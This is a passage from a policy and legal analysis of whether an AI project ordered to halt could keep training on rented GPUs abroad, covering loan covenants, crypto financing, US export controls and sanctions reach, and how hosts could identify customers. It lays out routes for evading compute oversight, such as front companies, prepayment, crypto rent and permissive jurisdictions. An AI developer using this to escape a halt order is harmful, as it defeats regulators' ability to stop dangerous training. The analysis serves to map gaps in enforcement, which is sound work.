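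Later borrowers with less certain income have had to pay higher interest. CoreWeave's loan of August 2026 runs for about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average only about three, according to the law firm Kirkland (2026). The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reports an interest rate 5.5 percentage points above the benchmark. Lambda, whose loan Moody's rated investment-grade, pays 3 points above the benchmark, according to Pulse 2.0's *Lambda Secures $926 Million GPU Term Loan With Baa2 Investment-Grade Rating*. A project that could promise only eight months' rent would give lenders much less to rely on than a customer with a three-year contract.

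Neoclouds also sell bonds, which usually place fewer conditions on how the company uses each machine. CoreWeave sold $1.75 billion of them shortly before it took out a loan tied to a contract with OpenAI (CoreWeave, 2025). Others sell shares. Nscale, a British neocloud, raised $1.1 billion from investors and borrowed another $1.4 billion against GPUs for clusters in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and Britain (Milbank, 2026). Shareholders can't demand their money back, though they can replace the directors.

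Sometimes a large technology company guarantees a smaller firm's payments, as Nvidia has done for a partner's lease. The lender can then rely on the guarantor's credit, but a guarantor would be unlikely to want to back a host that was defying a government. Customers who pay in advance also reduce how much a neocloud has to borrow.

Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that contracts with manufacturers, data center purchases and leases to customers must all be acceptable to lenders from the outset. A neocloud that borrows on these terms has usually chosen its main customers before the machines arrive.

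### The terms of one loan

CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), signed on May 15, sets out the conditions of a $3.1 billion loan. The borrower is a separate company that CoreWeave set up to hold the machines and the customer contracts they serve. CoreWeave (2026) told investors that there are two such contracts. Lenders cover 71.42% of the cost, plus fees. For most of the equipment, they release money only after the equipment has reached the site and the data hall has power and insurance. As security, they take the machines, the contracts, the bank accounts and the shares of the borrowing company.

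The borrower may sell computing only under the two contracts, apart from an exception whose details CoreWeave redacted. To replace a customer, it generally needs consent from lenders holding more than half the debt. They can't refuse unreasonably, and their silence for five business days counts as consent. For one of the contracts, CoreWeave doesn't need their consent if the new customer's credit is as good as the old customer's.

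These conditions are mostly about whether the customer can pay, and none depends on what it will compute. A new shell company hiding a fleeing project would struggle to meet them unless it paid in advance, but a rich and respectable front company might succeed.

The borrower also promises to comply with sanctions imposed by the United States, Canada, Britain, the European Union and the United Nations, and not to use the loan to support business with a sanctioned person that would violate those sanctions. A halt order isn't a sanction, so a host wouldn't break this promise just by serving a project that had been told to stop. It almost certainly would if it kept serving the project after the United States put the project on a sanctions list.

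Export controls fall under a general promise to obey every law that applies to the borrower or its property. That promise may not cover a halt order if the order binds only the tenant and the host is in another country.

The agreement gives the borrower different amounts of time to put things right.

| Event | Time before it becomes a default |
|---|---|
| The machines serve a customer outside the permitted contracts | None |
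| Loan money supports a sanctioned person's business in violation of sanctions | None |
| The borrower breaks another law, with serious effects on its business | 30 days after it learns of the problem |
| A customer contract ends early | None, once any grace period in that contract has passed |
| A court suspends or blocks a customer contract | 90 days to sign a comparable replacement |
| Income falls below 1.35 times the loan payments | Until 15 days after the accounts are due, if the owner adds cash |

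After a default, lenders holding more than half the debt can demand the whole balance at once and have their agent enforce the security. CoreWeave must try to get agreements from its landlords that give the lenders access to the machines. The lenders may not need this access, because they can take the shares of the borrowing company, appoint new managers and have them close the tenant's account.

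A host would struggle to hide a tenant from these lenders. They receive the serial numbers of the GPU racks within 60 days of each drawing, monthly reports on installation and quarterly reports on operations. Their representatives may also inspect the site after giving notice. A host that hid a fleeing project would have to falsify its reports, and inspectors could still ask what the machines were doing.

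A default gives lenders the right to act, but they may prefer to wait, because a project that pays well and on time is a better source of repayment than used servers. Lenders often waive breaches for this reason. Sanctions leave them much less free to do so, because a bank that accepted a sanctioned project's money could itself be breaking the law.

CoreWeave is a very large American borrower, so its agreement is only a rough guide to what a small foreign host would sign. An international lender would probably want stricter terms from a small company. A local bank that had known the owner for years might lend against the owner's land and personal guarantee without asking who used the GPUs. In a permissive country, lenders might also need a local court's help to take over the company, which could take months.

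### An example with 10,000 GPUs

Suppose a host buys 10,000 GPUs, with their servers and network, for $400 million. It borrows three-quarters of that, $300 million, at 10% over four years. These figures are illustrative. With equal yearly payments, it owes

300 × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10⁻⁴) ≈ $95 million a year,

or about $7.9 million a month.

At $3 an hour per GPU, the machines bring in about $263 million a year if customers rent all of them all the time. This example assumes that power, rent and staff cost $40 million a year when the machines are busy and $30 million when most are idle, and that one tenant uses 80% of the GPUs. The next table shows the host's monthly finances if that tenant leaves, or if it stays but no bank will handle its payments.

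| Millions of dollars a month | All customers pay | Main tenant leaves | Main tenant stays but can't pay lawfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental income | 21.9 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Running costs | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Loan payment | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Left over | 10.7 | −6.0 | −6.8 |

CoreWeave's lenders require a cash reserve equal to three months' interest and one month's principal. For this host, that would be about $13 million at the start of the loan. If the tenant left, the reserve would run out after about two months and the host would miss its third payment. A tenant that stayed without paying would drain the reserve slightly faster, so the host would do better to cut that tenant off.

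The host could be in default before it missed a payment. Under terms like CoreWeave's, losing the tenant's contract would be enough. Even without that clause, the host would break the minimum-income rule by the end of the second month. CoreWeave's lenders require income over three months to be at least 1.35 times the loan payments, and one good month followed by two bad ones would bring in only 0.94 times the payments.

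The result depends heavily on what the host did with its earlier profits. With every machine rented at $3 an hour, it would clear about $128 million a year after loan payments, and one year of those profits, if saved, could cover the shortfall for about 21 months. A host that had paid out its profits or spent them on more chips would not have these savings. A host that charged $2 an hour could save much less, since it would clear only about $40 million a year even at full occupancy.

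Now suppose the fleeing project itself rents all 10,000 GPUs, and they are H100s. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 290 days. The rent would comfortably cover the host's loan payments during that time, but when the project left, the host would still owe about $250 million. It would then have to find new customers, possibly while blacklisted.

If a host defaulted on its loans, the tenant's jobs would continue until the lenders took control or the host ran out of money for electricity. If the default came in the eighth month of a run, the project might finish before the lenders could get a local court to act. Lenders could therefore more easily prevent a host from accepting a project than interrupt one that is nearly done.

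### Who finances data centers in Southeast Asia

Most of Southeast Asia's data centers depend on bank loans, whereas American hyperscalers pay for theirs largely with their own cash, bonds and private credit. Garcia Herrero counts $48 billion in syndicated loans (loans shared by several lenders) for data centers in the region since 2023. Banks from the region provided 31%, the largest share of any known group, followed by European banks with 19% and Chinese banks with 12%. The remaining 38%, about $18 billion, came from other lenders or ones she couldn't identify.

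These loans mostly pay for buildings and power, because the region's data centers are mainly colocation sites. A fleeing project could therefore face two sets of lenders, one lending to the landlord and the other to the neocloud that rents from it. The landlord's lenders have no claim on the GPUs, but they can pressure the landlord. In the Megaspeed case, a landlord told its lenders that it was dropping its blacklisted tenant.

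Some operators also have foreign owners. US private equity firms own four of the ten largest operators, and all four are considering sales, according to Garcia Herrero. An American owner would have to take an American halt order seriously, and one trying to sell would be especially anxious to avoid a scandal. That pressure would weaken if a local or Chinese buyer took over.

Chinese banks might lend to a host that had upset Washington. Garcia Herrero reports that 15 of them pledged $18.9 billion, or 64%, of a loan to ByteDance, reportedly for data centers in Southeast Asia. They can also lend in yuan, which is cheaper. But ByteDance is one of China's largest companies, and it is unclear whether the banks would lend to a small foreign host whose tenant was evading a halt order. They would surely refuse if China's government supported the halt.

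Lenders can become wary quickly, as they did in Malaysia in November 2026, when the Megaspeed affair was a growing scandal and the industry was expecting new US chip controls. According to bankers interviewed for *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026), about half of the financing deals for planned data centers had stalled. The bankers expected delays of up to six months, until Washington made its position clear. An executive at a local investment bank said "no lender will touch you" once the United States starts investigating a company.

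The bankers spoke anonymously, and the stalled deals were for data centers that didn't exist yet. Teoh doesn't report that any bank called in a loan on a running site. The lenders also had an ordinary commercial worry, since a data center without GPUs has nothing to rent out. A host whose cluster was already running might therefore have been unaffected in those months, unless it needed to expand or replace an expiring loan.

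YTL Power, whose group has a data center business in Malaysia, lost an eighth of its market value that week as investors tried to work out how much of its capacity Megaspeed rented. A publicly traded data center owner can lose far more in market value than one tenant pays in rent.

### Paying without banks

A rich founder could buy the machines outright. The 10,000 GPUs in the example cost $400 million, which some founders of AI companies could afford on paper. But most of their wealth is usually in shares of the company that the government has just halted, and those shares might be worth little or impossible to sell. The founder would also have to get the money out before the home state froze it. Money already held abroad, in someone else's name or in cryptocurrency, would be much more useful.

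The project could also pay in advance. If the host received the full $210 million for a run of 10²⁶ operations, it could repay 70% of the $300 million loan in the example, and it might use savings to repay the rest and be free of its lenders. Repaying early can be expensive, though. Under CoreWeave's agreement, the fee is 2% in the second year, 1% in the third, and potentially much higher in the first.

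Prepayment shifts the risk to the project. A host paid $210 million up front could shut the project down after a month and keep the money, and a project defying one court can't easily ask another to enforce its contract. The project could pay monthly instead, but then the host would still depend on its lenders.

A host might also own machines it has already paid for. Lambda must repay its whole loan by the end of 2030, and CoreWeave's $3.1 billion loan ends in November 2031. CoreWeave's loan agreement assumes that the GPUs will be useful for six years, so some should still be working when the debt is gone. Lockwood notes that when an AI start-up fails, the provider that bought GPUs for it is left with aging hardware and no customer. If that provider had no debt, it would answer only to its owners and might welcome any tenant. A debt-free provider seems a more likely host than a new company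 that has just borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Tether and Northern Data

Cryptocurrency companies have a lot of money and are used to working outside the banking system. Tether issues the most widely used stablecoin, a digital token that it promises to redeem for one dollar. It was the majority owner of Northern Data, a German company that mined bitcoin and then moved into AI. COIN360 reports that Tether held about 54% of the shares and that Northern Data had roughly 22,400 GPUs (about 20,400 H100s and 2,000 H200s).

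Tether had also lent the company €610 million, according to CoinMarketCap's *Tether ทุ่ม 150 ล้านดอลลาร์ในดีลโครงสร้างพื้นฐาน AI ของ Rumble*. If the company had spent all of it on GPUs, each one would have cost about €27,000. So a single crypto company lent enough for a cluster larger than the 18-megawatt site in the earlier examples. Tether was both the main lender and the main owner, so it had little reason to call in the loan over a customer it approved of.

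In November 2025, Rumble, an American video platform listed on Nasdaq, agreed to make an offer for Northern Data. It would give 2.0281 new Rumble shares for each Northern Data share, according to Rumble's law firm, Willkie (2025). Half of Tether's loan was to become Rumble shares at $7.88 each, and Rumble was to refinance the rest. Northern Data had already sold its mining business for up to $200 million. Rumble's acquisition closed in June 2026, leaving it with about 85.2% of Northern Data, according to *Rumble Closes Acquisition Of Northern Data* (Chowdhry, 2026).

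Tether stayed in the business. Under the deal, it was to become Rumble's largest shareholder, and it promised to buy up to $150 million of GPU services from the combined company. That would make it an owner, a lender and a customer of the same cluster. A crypto company in that position could keep a host running after other tenants had left.

But the arrangement was always tied to regulated finance. Northern Data's shares traded on a German exchange. According to Simply Wall St, one condition of the takeover was that the US Securities and Exchange Commission clear the registration of Rumble's new shares. The GPUs now belong to a company subject to US securities law. Tether holds much of its reserves in US government debt, so it has a lot to lose in a dispute with the US government. It can also freeze tokens in its customers' wallets, and has often done so for law enforcement.

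Nothing suggests that Tether or Northern Data ever considered sheltering a halted project. Their case shows that crypto money can pay for a large cluster without a bank in charge. A smaller investor with its wealth in bitcoin, which no company can freeze, would have fewer ties to the United States but also less money.

### Why dollars matter

CoreWeave's loan payments are due in dollars by 2 p.m. New York time. International loans and GPU purchases are usually in dollars too, even when neither side is American. Most banks outside the United States can't settle large dollar payments directly, so they keep accounts at banks that can, often in New York. A dollar transfer from Kuala Lumpur to Singapore may pass through one of those accounts.

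If the United States objected to a Malaysian bank serving a host that rents GPUs to a halted project, the bank would risk losing the dollar accounts it needs to serve importers and exporters. It would probably close the host's account long before a court ordered it to, even if it saw nothing wrong with the host's business. A bank that does little international business would have less to fear, but it would also be less able to send money abroad.

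The host could try to avoid dollars by paying its staff and electricity bills in local currency, borrowing in yuan or accepting stablecoins as rent. A loan like CoreWeave's would make crypto payments difficult, because the borrower must try to have customers pay into an account that the lenders can take over after a default. The lenders also receive the account statements, so they could see who was paying.

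A crypto-funded host needs much more ordinary money if it has debt. In the example, a fully rented host with a loan needs about $11.2 million a month in currency that banks and suppliers will accept. Without the loan, it needs only $3.3 million for running costs and can keep the rest of the rent in cryptocurrency. A local dealer might be able to exchange that much each month, though exchanges that large would be hard to hide from a government looking for them.

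## How far does US and other foreign law reach into a host's data center?

A bank can drop a host without a government order, but a government needs a legal claim to force a foreign data center to stop work. It can base that claim on where the machines are, who runs them, where the chips came from or how the money moves.

### Territory

The country where the data center is located can order the operator to stop, tell the utility to cut the power, or send police to seize the servers. No other country can lawfully do these things there without its permission.

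*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a state may still claim authority over conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. A home state could argue that a dangerous AI project has such effects wherever its computers are. The state's courts might agree, but their judgment would have no force in Johor unless Malaysian authorities chose to act on it.

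The home state could instead seek extradition of the project's staff. Extradition treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so courts in a country that permits the project's work could refuse to hand people over for ignoring a halt order. They would have less reason to refuse if the staff had stolen the weights from an employer that obeyed the order, because theft of trade secrets is a crime in many countries.

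### Nationality

A state can also give orders to its own companies and citizens abroad. If an American company runs a cluster in Indonesia, the US government can order the company to close a tenant's account without help from Indonesian police, and an engineer in New Jersey can do this remotely. The CLOUD Act of 2018 also requires American providers to hand over data they control, wherever they store it, when investigators have a valid warrant.

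American staff remain subject to US law after they move abroad. In 1932, the Supreme Court upheld $60,000 in fines on Harry Blackmer, an oil executive living in France who had ignored subpoenas to testify. The government could collect the fines from property he had left in the United States, but they didn't make him return. A founder who still owned a house and shares in the United States could lose them in the same way.

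Richardson and colleagues estimated how much foreign computing the United States could reach through the companies that operate it. In 2024, they used an AI search tool to look for projects in each of 193 countries and checked the results by hand against news articles, government announcements and industry reports. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with a combined investment of $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services there. Chip counts were rarely public, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure of computing power.

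US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by value. Among projects reported to involve AI, the shares were 27% and 56%. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects and 5% by value. The researchers combined the 48% with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is inside the United States:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76.

The United States might therefore have a claim based on territory or nationality to about three-quarters of the world's computing power. The researchers caution that control would also depend on whether companies cooperate and what agreements exist between the governments.

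The estimate is rough. The researchers couldn't identify an operator for 53% of the projects, or 36% by value. The American share by value would stay at 48% if none of those operators were American and rise to 84% if all of them were. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before the announcement of Stargate UAE. The researchers searched for "sovereign compute projects", which would tend to bring up government-backed schemes and large announcements rather than small private GPU clouds.

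A fleeing project needs only one willing host, so the number of foreign operators matters more to it than their share of investment. Known American operators ran fewer than one project in five. Many of the others probably had no advanced GPUs, so the figures don't show how many suitable hosts the United States couldn't reach this way.

### The origin of the chips

Nvidia designs its GPUs in the United States, but most of them come from factories in Taiwan and may never enter the US. US export controls still cover them under the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies to listed goods made abroad if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is a direct product of such technology or software. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American design software or machinery.

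Richardson and colleagues found American-designed GPUs in every AI project whose GPUs they had information about. US jurisdiction based on chip design therefore reaches hosts with no American owner, staff or customers, and it still applies after a dealer resells a chip.

The rule's main weakness is that it applies only when chips move or when their use or user changes. A host that bought its chips lawfully and keeps them in the same building for the same purpose usually doesn't need to apply for anything. If it breaks the rules, BIS can fine it, but a company with no property in the United States may never pay.

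### Money

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad and then freeze property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury administers most of these freezes. Americans may not do business with the target without permission, and banks must block its money when it reaches the United States. The Treasury used this power against BitRiver, a Russian crypto-mining host.

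The US government could more easily freeze an American project's property if the project moved abroad. While the project remained a wholly American company at home, the government would struggle to identify a foreign threat or a foreign interest in the project's property. Registering a company abroad and renting machines from a foreign host would create both.

Secondary sanctions also reach foreigners who deal with the target. The United States threatens to cut off a foreign bank or supplier from the American market, even if the transaction had no connection to the United States. The European Union forbids its companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, but many comply anyway because they don't want to lose their American business.

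Congress excluded "informational materials" such as books and films from the 1977 act. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, one litigant has argued that an AI model and its outputs fall under this exception. If a court agreed, the government might be unable to use the act to stop a project from sending its weights abroad. The exception would do much less to protect the project's rent payments or the servers it used.

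### The rule of November 19, 2026

The newest US controls on foreign data centers restrict who may rent chips based on the chips' origin. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, meaning it took effect on publication and the public could comment afterward.

The rule requires a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data center that provides a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or Country Group D:5. The data center can be anywhere in the world. BIS considers applications case by case, and the requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommendation systems, such as those online shops use.

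The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at more than 12 million TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. That matches a conversion by another law firm, Perkins Coie, which equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. The threshold is therefore

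12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

They would need a little over one megawatt, about 6% of the 18-megawatt site in the earlier examples. At 40% of peak speed, they would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Any Chinese customer that rented enough machines to train a large model in a reasonable time would far exceed the threshold. But a Chinese customer could run the thousand AI workers from the earlier example, which need only about 450 H100s, without triggering the rule.

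A company can't avoid the threshold simply by dividing a customer's machines among buildings. BIS adds together "linked data centers", which operate as a single system, sharing resources and workloads and copying data between them. It is less clear how BIS would count machines that a customer rents from several unrelated hosts and connects itself, as in the distributed training experiments of 2026. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider raising how BIS aggregates data centers in their comments to the agency.

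The rule also covers later changes of use. If a host buys chips for a local bank and then rents more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company, the host needs a license, even if the chips have never moved. Someone who bought the chips second-hand has the same duty.

This is a large change for BIS, which took the view in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power over the internet wasn't subject to export controls. A commentary from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the new rule narrows that exemption without ending it.

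Data centers that were already serving these customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This wording suggests that BIS would restrict their next order of chips, since it has no direct way to disconnect the chips they already have.

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the final customer is. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also restores earlier license requirements for three country groups that together include Kazakhstan and the Gulf states.

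Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that the exemption depends on monthly reports. The exemption gives American companies an advantage in building new clusters in Southeast Asia. As their share of the region's chips grows, the United States will be able to reach more of those chips through the companies' nationality as well.

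BIS also threatens to penalize countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. It may restrict their exports to the United States, require licenses for their chips or lower their standing in the US export control system. It may also put the people and companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. Any of these penalties would probably cost a country far more than it could earn by taxing one AI site.

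### Why a fleeing American project isn't covered

The remote-access control depends on where the customer has its headquarters or ultimate parent. An American project that registered a new company in Paraguay or Switzerland would be outside Macau and Country Group D:5, so a host could rent it 100,000 H100s without triggering the control. The threatened penalties for countries that tolerate evasion wouldn't apply either, because renting to this project wouldn't evade the rule.

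The project could still bring itself under the control by mistake. Perkins Coie's January 2025 list of Country Group D:5 included Belarus, Lebanon and Nicaragua as well as China, Russia and Iran. A founder who chose one of these countries because it is indifferent to American courts would give BIS a reason to act against the host, as would a Chinese investor who bought enough of the project to become its parent.

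A host in one of the five named countries would also need a license for new chips, whoever its customers were. BIS could use the application to ask about existing tenants. If the host had Chinese customers, it might need a license to keep serving them, and BIS could make that license conditional on turning the fleeing project away.

Renting machines that are already in Malaysia is harder to classify. US export rules treat a change of end user within a country as a transfer, and transfers within Malaysia now need a license. BIS could argue that a new tenant is a new end user. The host would answer that it still owns and operates the chips, and that BIS has long treated remote computing as a service. The November rule supports the host's view, because its special conditions for Chinese tenants would have been less necessary if every change of tenant already counted as a transfer.

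The same rule removed the classification for model weights from the US export control list. The Biden administration had created it in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models of 2026 fell below that threshold. Without that classification, a project can probably copy weights to a server in most countries without a license, unless another restriction applies.

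### Four ways to close the gap

BIS could put the host on the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed in November 2026. Suppliers would then need a license to send the host US-controlled chips or spare parts. Listing only the fleeing project might do less. The project couldn't receive chips of its own, but a host might still be able to rent chips to it if remote computing is a service rather than an export. BIS would therefore have good reason to list both the host and the project.

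BIS could also amend the November rule to cover customers that are evading a halt order, wherever they are based. It has just shown that it can put such a rule into effect before taking comments. Congress could give it firmer authority. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The act would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology.

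An asset freeze would affect more of the host's business than either step, because it would cover payments as well as goods. Treasury could freeze the project's property and then threaten banks that served the host. The government would first need to declare an emergency or find an existing one that applied.

The quickest way to cut off a host's supplies would be an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a license for a particular transaction. Just Security, an online law journal, reports that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Letters to Nvidia and each server maker could stop shipments to the host without any public notice.

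A letter could also cover the project's weights. If Commerce sent one before the weights left the United States, sending a copy abroad without a license would be illegal. The ban on knowingly servicing illegally exported items also covers storing and using them, so a host that knew the weights had been exported illegally could break the law just by keeping them on its disks. A letter wouldn't work against a copy that left the country before the letter arrived.

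The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. That is a strong objection to controlling model weights, which someone can copy in an hour, but a weaker objection to using export controls against a fleeing project that wants to keep training, which still needs thousands of chips in a building with a large electricity supply.

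### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026, the US government used an "is informed" letter against an AI developer. The letter is the best evidence so far of how broadly officials are willing to interpret their export control powers.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The letter ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. R Street reports that both were off by midnight.

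Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the danger as much more serious and said Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

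The order's legal basis was doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review, Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. Commerce also treated letting a foreigner use a model as exporting it. But a user sends a question and gets an answer without receiving the weights, and BIS had previously said that potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face but thinks it far from clear that remote use is an export.

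Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order before the letter went out, and that none needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). About two weeks later, Commerce exempted a list of named organizations and Anthropic's own foreign staff, as Tech Policy Press reports. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

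A single department had two models withdrawn worldwide within hours, on a legal theory it had never applied to an AI model before. Anthropic publicly disagreed but obeyed. The wording of the November rule would probably not deter a government willing to do this if it wanted to stop a fleeing project.

But Anthropic is an American company, with its offices and executives within reach of American courts, so the case is weak evidence about whether a foreign host would obey such a letter. The order also stopped people from using two models but didn't tell Anthropic to stop developing new ones.

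### Four possible hosts

How the four grounds overlap depends on the host. The table covers the case where the United States has ordered an American project to stop and the chips are already running.

| Host | Territory | Nationality | Chips | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-listed American neocloud with a site in Spain | Spain | Strong US claim on the parent company | Strong, because it needs new chips constantly | Strong |
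| Dutch or Australian company with a site at home | The Netherlands or Australia | No direct US claim, except on American staff | Strong if it wants to grow | Strong if it has American shareholders and customers |
| Singapore company with a site in Malaysia | Malaysia | Singapore | New chips and transfers need a US license | Strong if it borrows or trades in dollars |
| Locally owned company in a permissive country | The permissive country | The permissive country | Weak until the host needs new chips | Weak if it has no debt and is paid locally |

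The American neocloud would be the easiest to stop. Its managers in the United States could be held in contempt of court for ignoring an order, and they have remote access to the machines in Spain. They should be able to close one account within an evening, which is how long Anthropic needed to withdraw two models. The Spanish government's view of the order would matter little unless it seized the site or forbade the company to comply.

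Nebius, a Dutch company, and IREN, an Australian one, are both listed on Nasdaq, but their other ties to the United States give its government more leverage over them. The listing makes them answerable to American securities regulators, but doesn't let the government choose their customers. IREN also has large data centers in the United States, which are under American jurisdiction, and Nebius has its contract with Meta to protect.

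The United States would probably ask the Dutch or Australian government for help before threatening the company. Both are close allies and could issue their own orders against the project. If the ally refused because it thought the halt unjustified, the company would face conflicting pressures, but its American business would be worth far more than one tenant. A smaller Dutch cloud without American customers could resist US pressure for longer.

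Two governments could act against the Singapore company. Singapore could investigate the directors and their bank accounts, and Malaysia could close the building. The project would need both governments to do nothing, but both countries depend heavily on trade with the United States and are on the list of five countries. Splitting authority between them might still give the project some time, because each government could wait for the other to act first.

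The locally owned company would be the hardest for the United States to reach. It has no American parent to receive an order. BIS could blacklist it, but its chips can run without new supplies for longer than a training run lasts. Treasury would have no dollars to freeze. Prosecutors could charge its owner, who would then have to avoid traveling to countries that extradite to the United States.

The United States' remaining option would be to pressure the permissive country's government, for example by threatening tariffs or a ban on chip sales. That government has authority over its own territory and could end the run in an afternoon. The company would then be no safer than Kazakhstan's registered miners were when their government cut them off. If the host's government refused, the United States would have no legal way to enter the data center.

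### When another state orders the halt

The United States is almost the only country that can claim jurisdiction over a data center because of its chips. Any other state that ordered a halt would have to rely on territory, nationality and money, or ask the United States for help.

China would have considerable power over its own citizens, many of whom have families and property there, but less over foreign data centers. Richardson and colleagues found that Chinese companies operated almost none of the AI projects by value, though the figure is probably too low because data on Chinese investment is poor. Chinese operators were concentrated in a few countries, including Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh, which a project fleeing China would have reason to avoid.

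The November 2026 rule would unintentionally help China stop the project. If the fleeing project still had a Chinese parent, a host would need a US license to rent it more than about 760 H100s, and a supplier that knew of the plan would need one to send the chips. A new company owned personally by the founders would be a harder case, because BIS requires hosts to look for direct and indirect ownership or control by people in China. The United States could grant the license if it wanted the researchers and didn't share China's reasons for stopping them.

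The European Union could freeze a project's assets in Europe and give orders to companies like Nebius. European banks also lend to many data centers in Southeast Asia. But the EU has no rule that applies to Nvidia's chips worldwide, and an American host could ignore a European halt order if Washington opposed the order. A European project would be much safer in the United States than in Malaysia, but its protection would come from the American government rather than from its host.

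After the project had left, a small country could do little more than charge the people involved and ask other governments to send them back.

If the United States and China both supported the halt, the host would have trouble replacing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, or dollar loans with yuan loans. It would have to finish the project's work with the machines, spare parts and cash it already had, while both governments put pressure on the country where it operated.

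## Would a private host know whom it was serving?

A government can pressure a host only after someone connects that host to the fleeing project. The project might also hide its identity from the host by renting through a new, unfamiliar company. Whether the host found out would depend on what it could observe and whether it asked about the rest.

### What the machines reveal

For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues interviewed six computing providers and read the privacy policies of several more. They found that customers can falsify much of what they tell a provider, such as a name or billing address, but can hardly alter the billing records, which show how many machines of each type a customer used and for how long.

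A host can calculate an upper limit on a customer's computing from its billing records. The 225-day training run in the earlier example, on 12,900 H100s, would appear as about 70 million GPU-hours, or at most 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. From that total, the host could tell that the customer might have trained a model the size of most Claude models of 2026.

Power and network measurements help show what kind of work a customer is doing. A large training run keeps thousands of GPUs steadily busy, sends data among them in regular patterns and exchanges little data with the internet. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software identified, with 95% accuracy, which of ten model designs an AI job used. Other classifiers did about as well on scientific computing jobs, some using only power draw, which even a landlord can measure. But the researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves on a few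 kinds of hardware, and real customers' jobs are more varied. Even at 95% accuracy, a provider would misclassify about ten of 200 large jobs.

A host would have to open a customer's files to see its code, training data or weights. Cloud contracts normally forbid that, and some providers offer "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted even while the chip works on it. So a host could tell that someone was training a large model, but not that the model came from a halted project. Nvidia's checks on where its chips are wouldn't reveal that either.

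The table applies these findings to the three business models, based on who runs which equipment.

| Information | Cloud service | Bare-metal provider | Landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed the contract and who pays | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the tenant may be a neocloud with customers of its own |
| Number of GPUs and hours of use | Exactly | Exactly | Roughly, from the power draw |
| Traffic among the machines | Yes | Yes, if it runs the network | No |
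| How busy each GPU is | Yes | Only if the customer shares it | No |
| Code, data and weights | Only by opening the customer's files | Only by opening the customer's files | No |

### Checks modeled on banking

FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, requires US banks to identify and verify the people who own or control a company that opens an account, according to its *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a similar duty for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power.

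The proposed checks would apply to customers using at least as much computing power as it took to train the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. The provider would record the customer's registration, its directors, and everyone who controlled it or owned at least 25%. It would ask for the general purpose of the work and monitor whether the pattern of use matched. It would also compare the names with US blacklists and report high-risk customers to the government, which could order it to cut them off. The warning signs include money with no clear source and requests for far more computing power than leading models need. A well-funded project using a new company with no history might show both.

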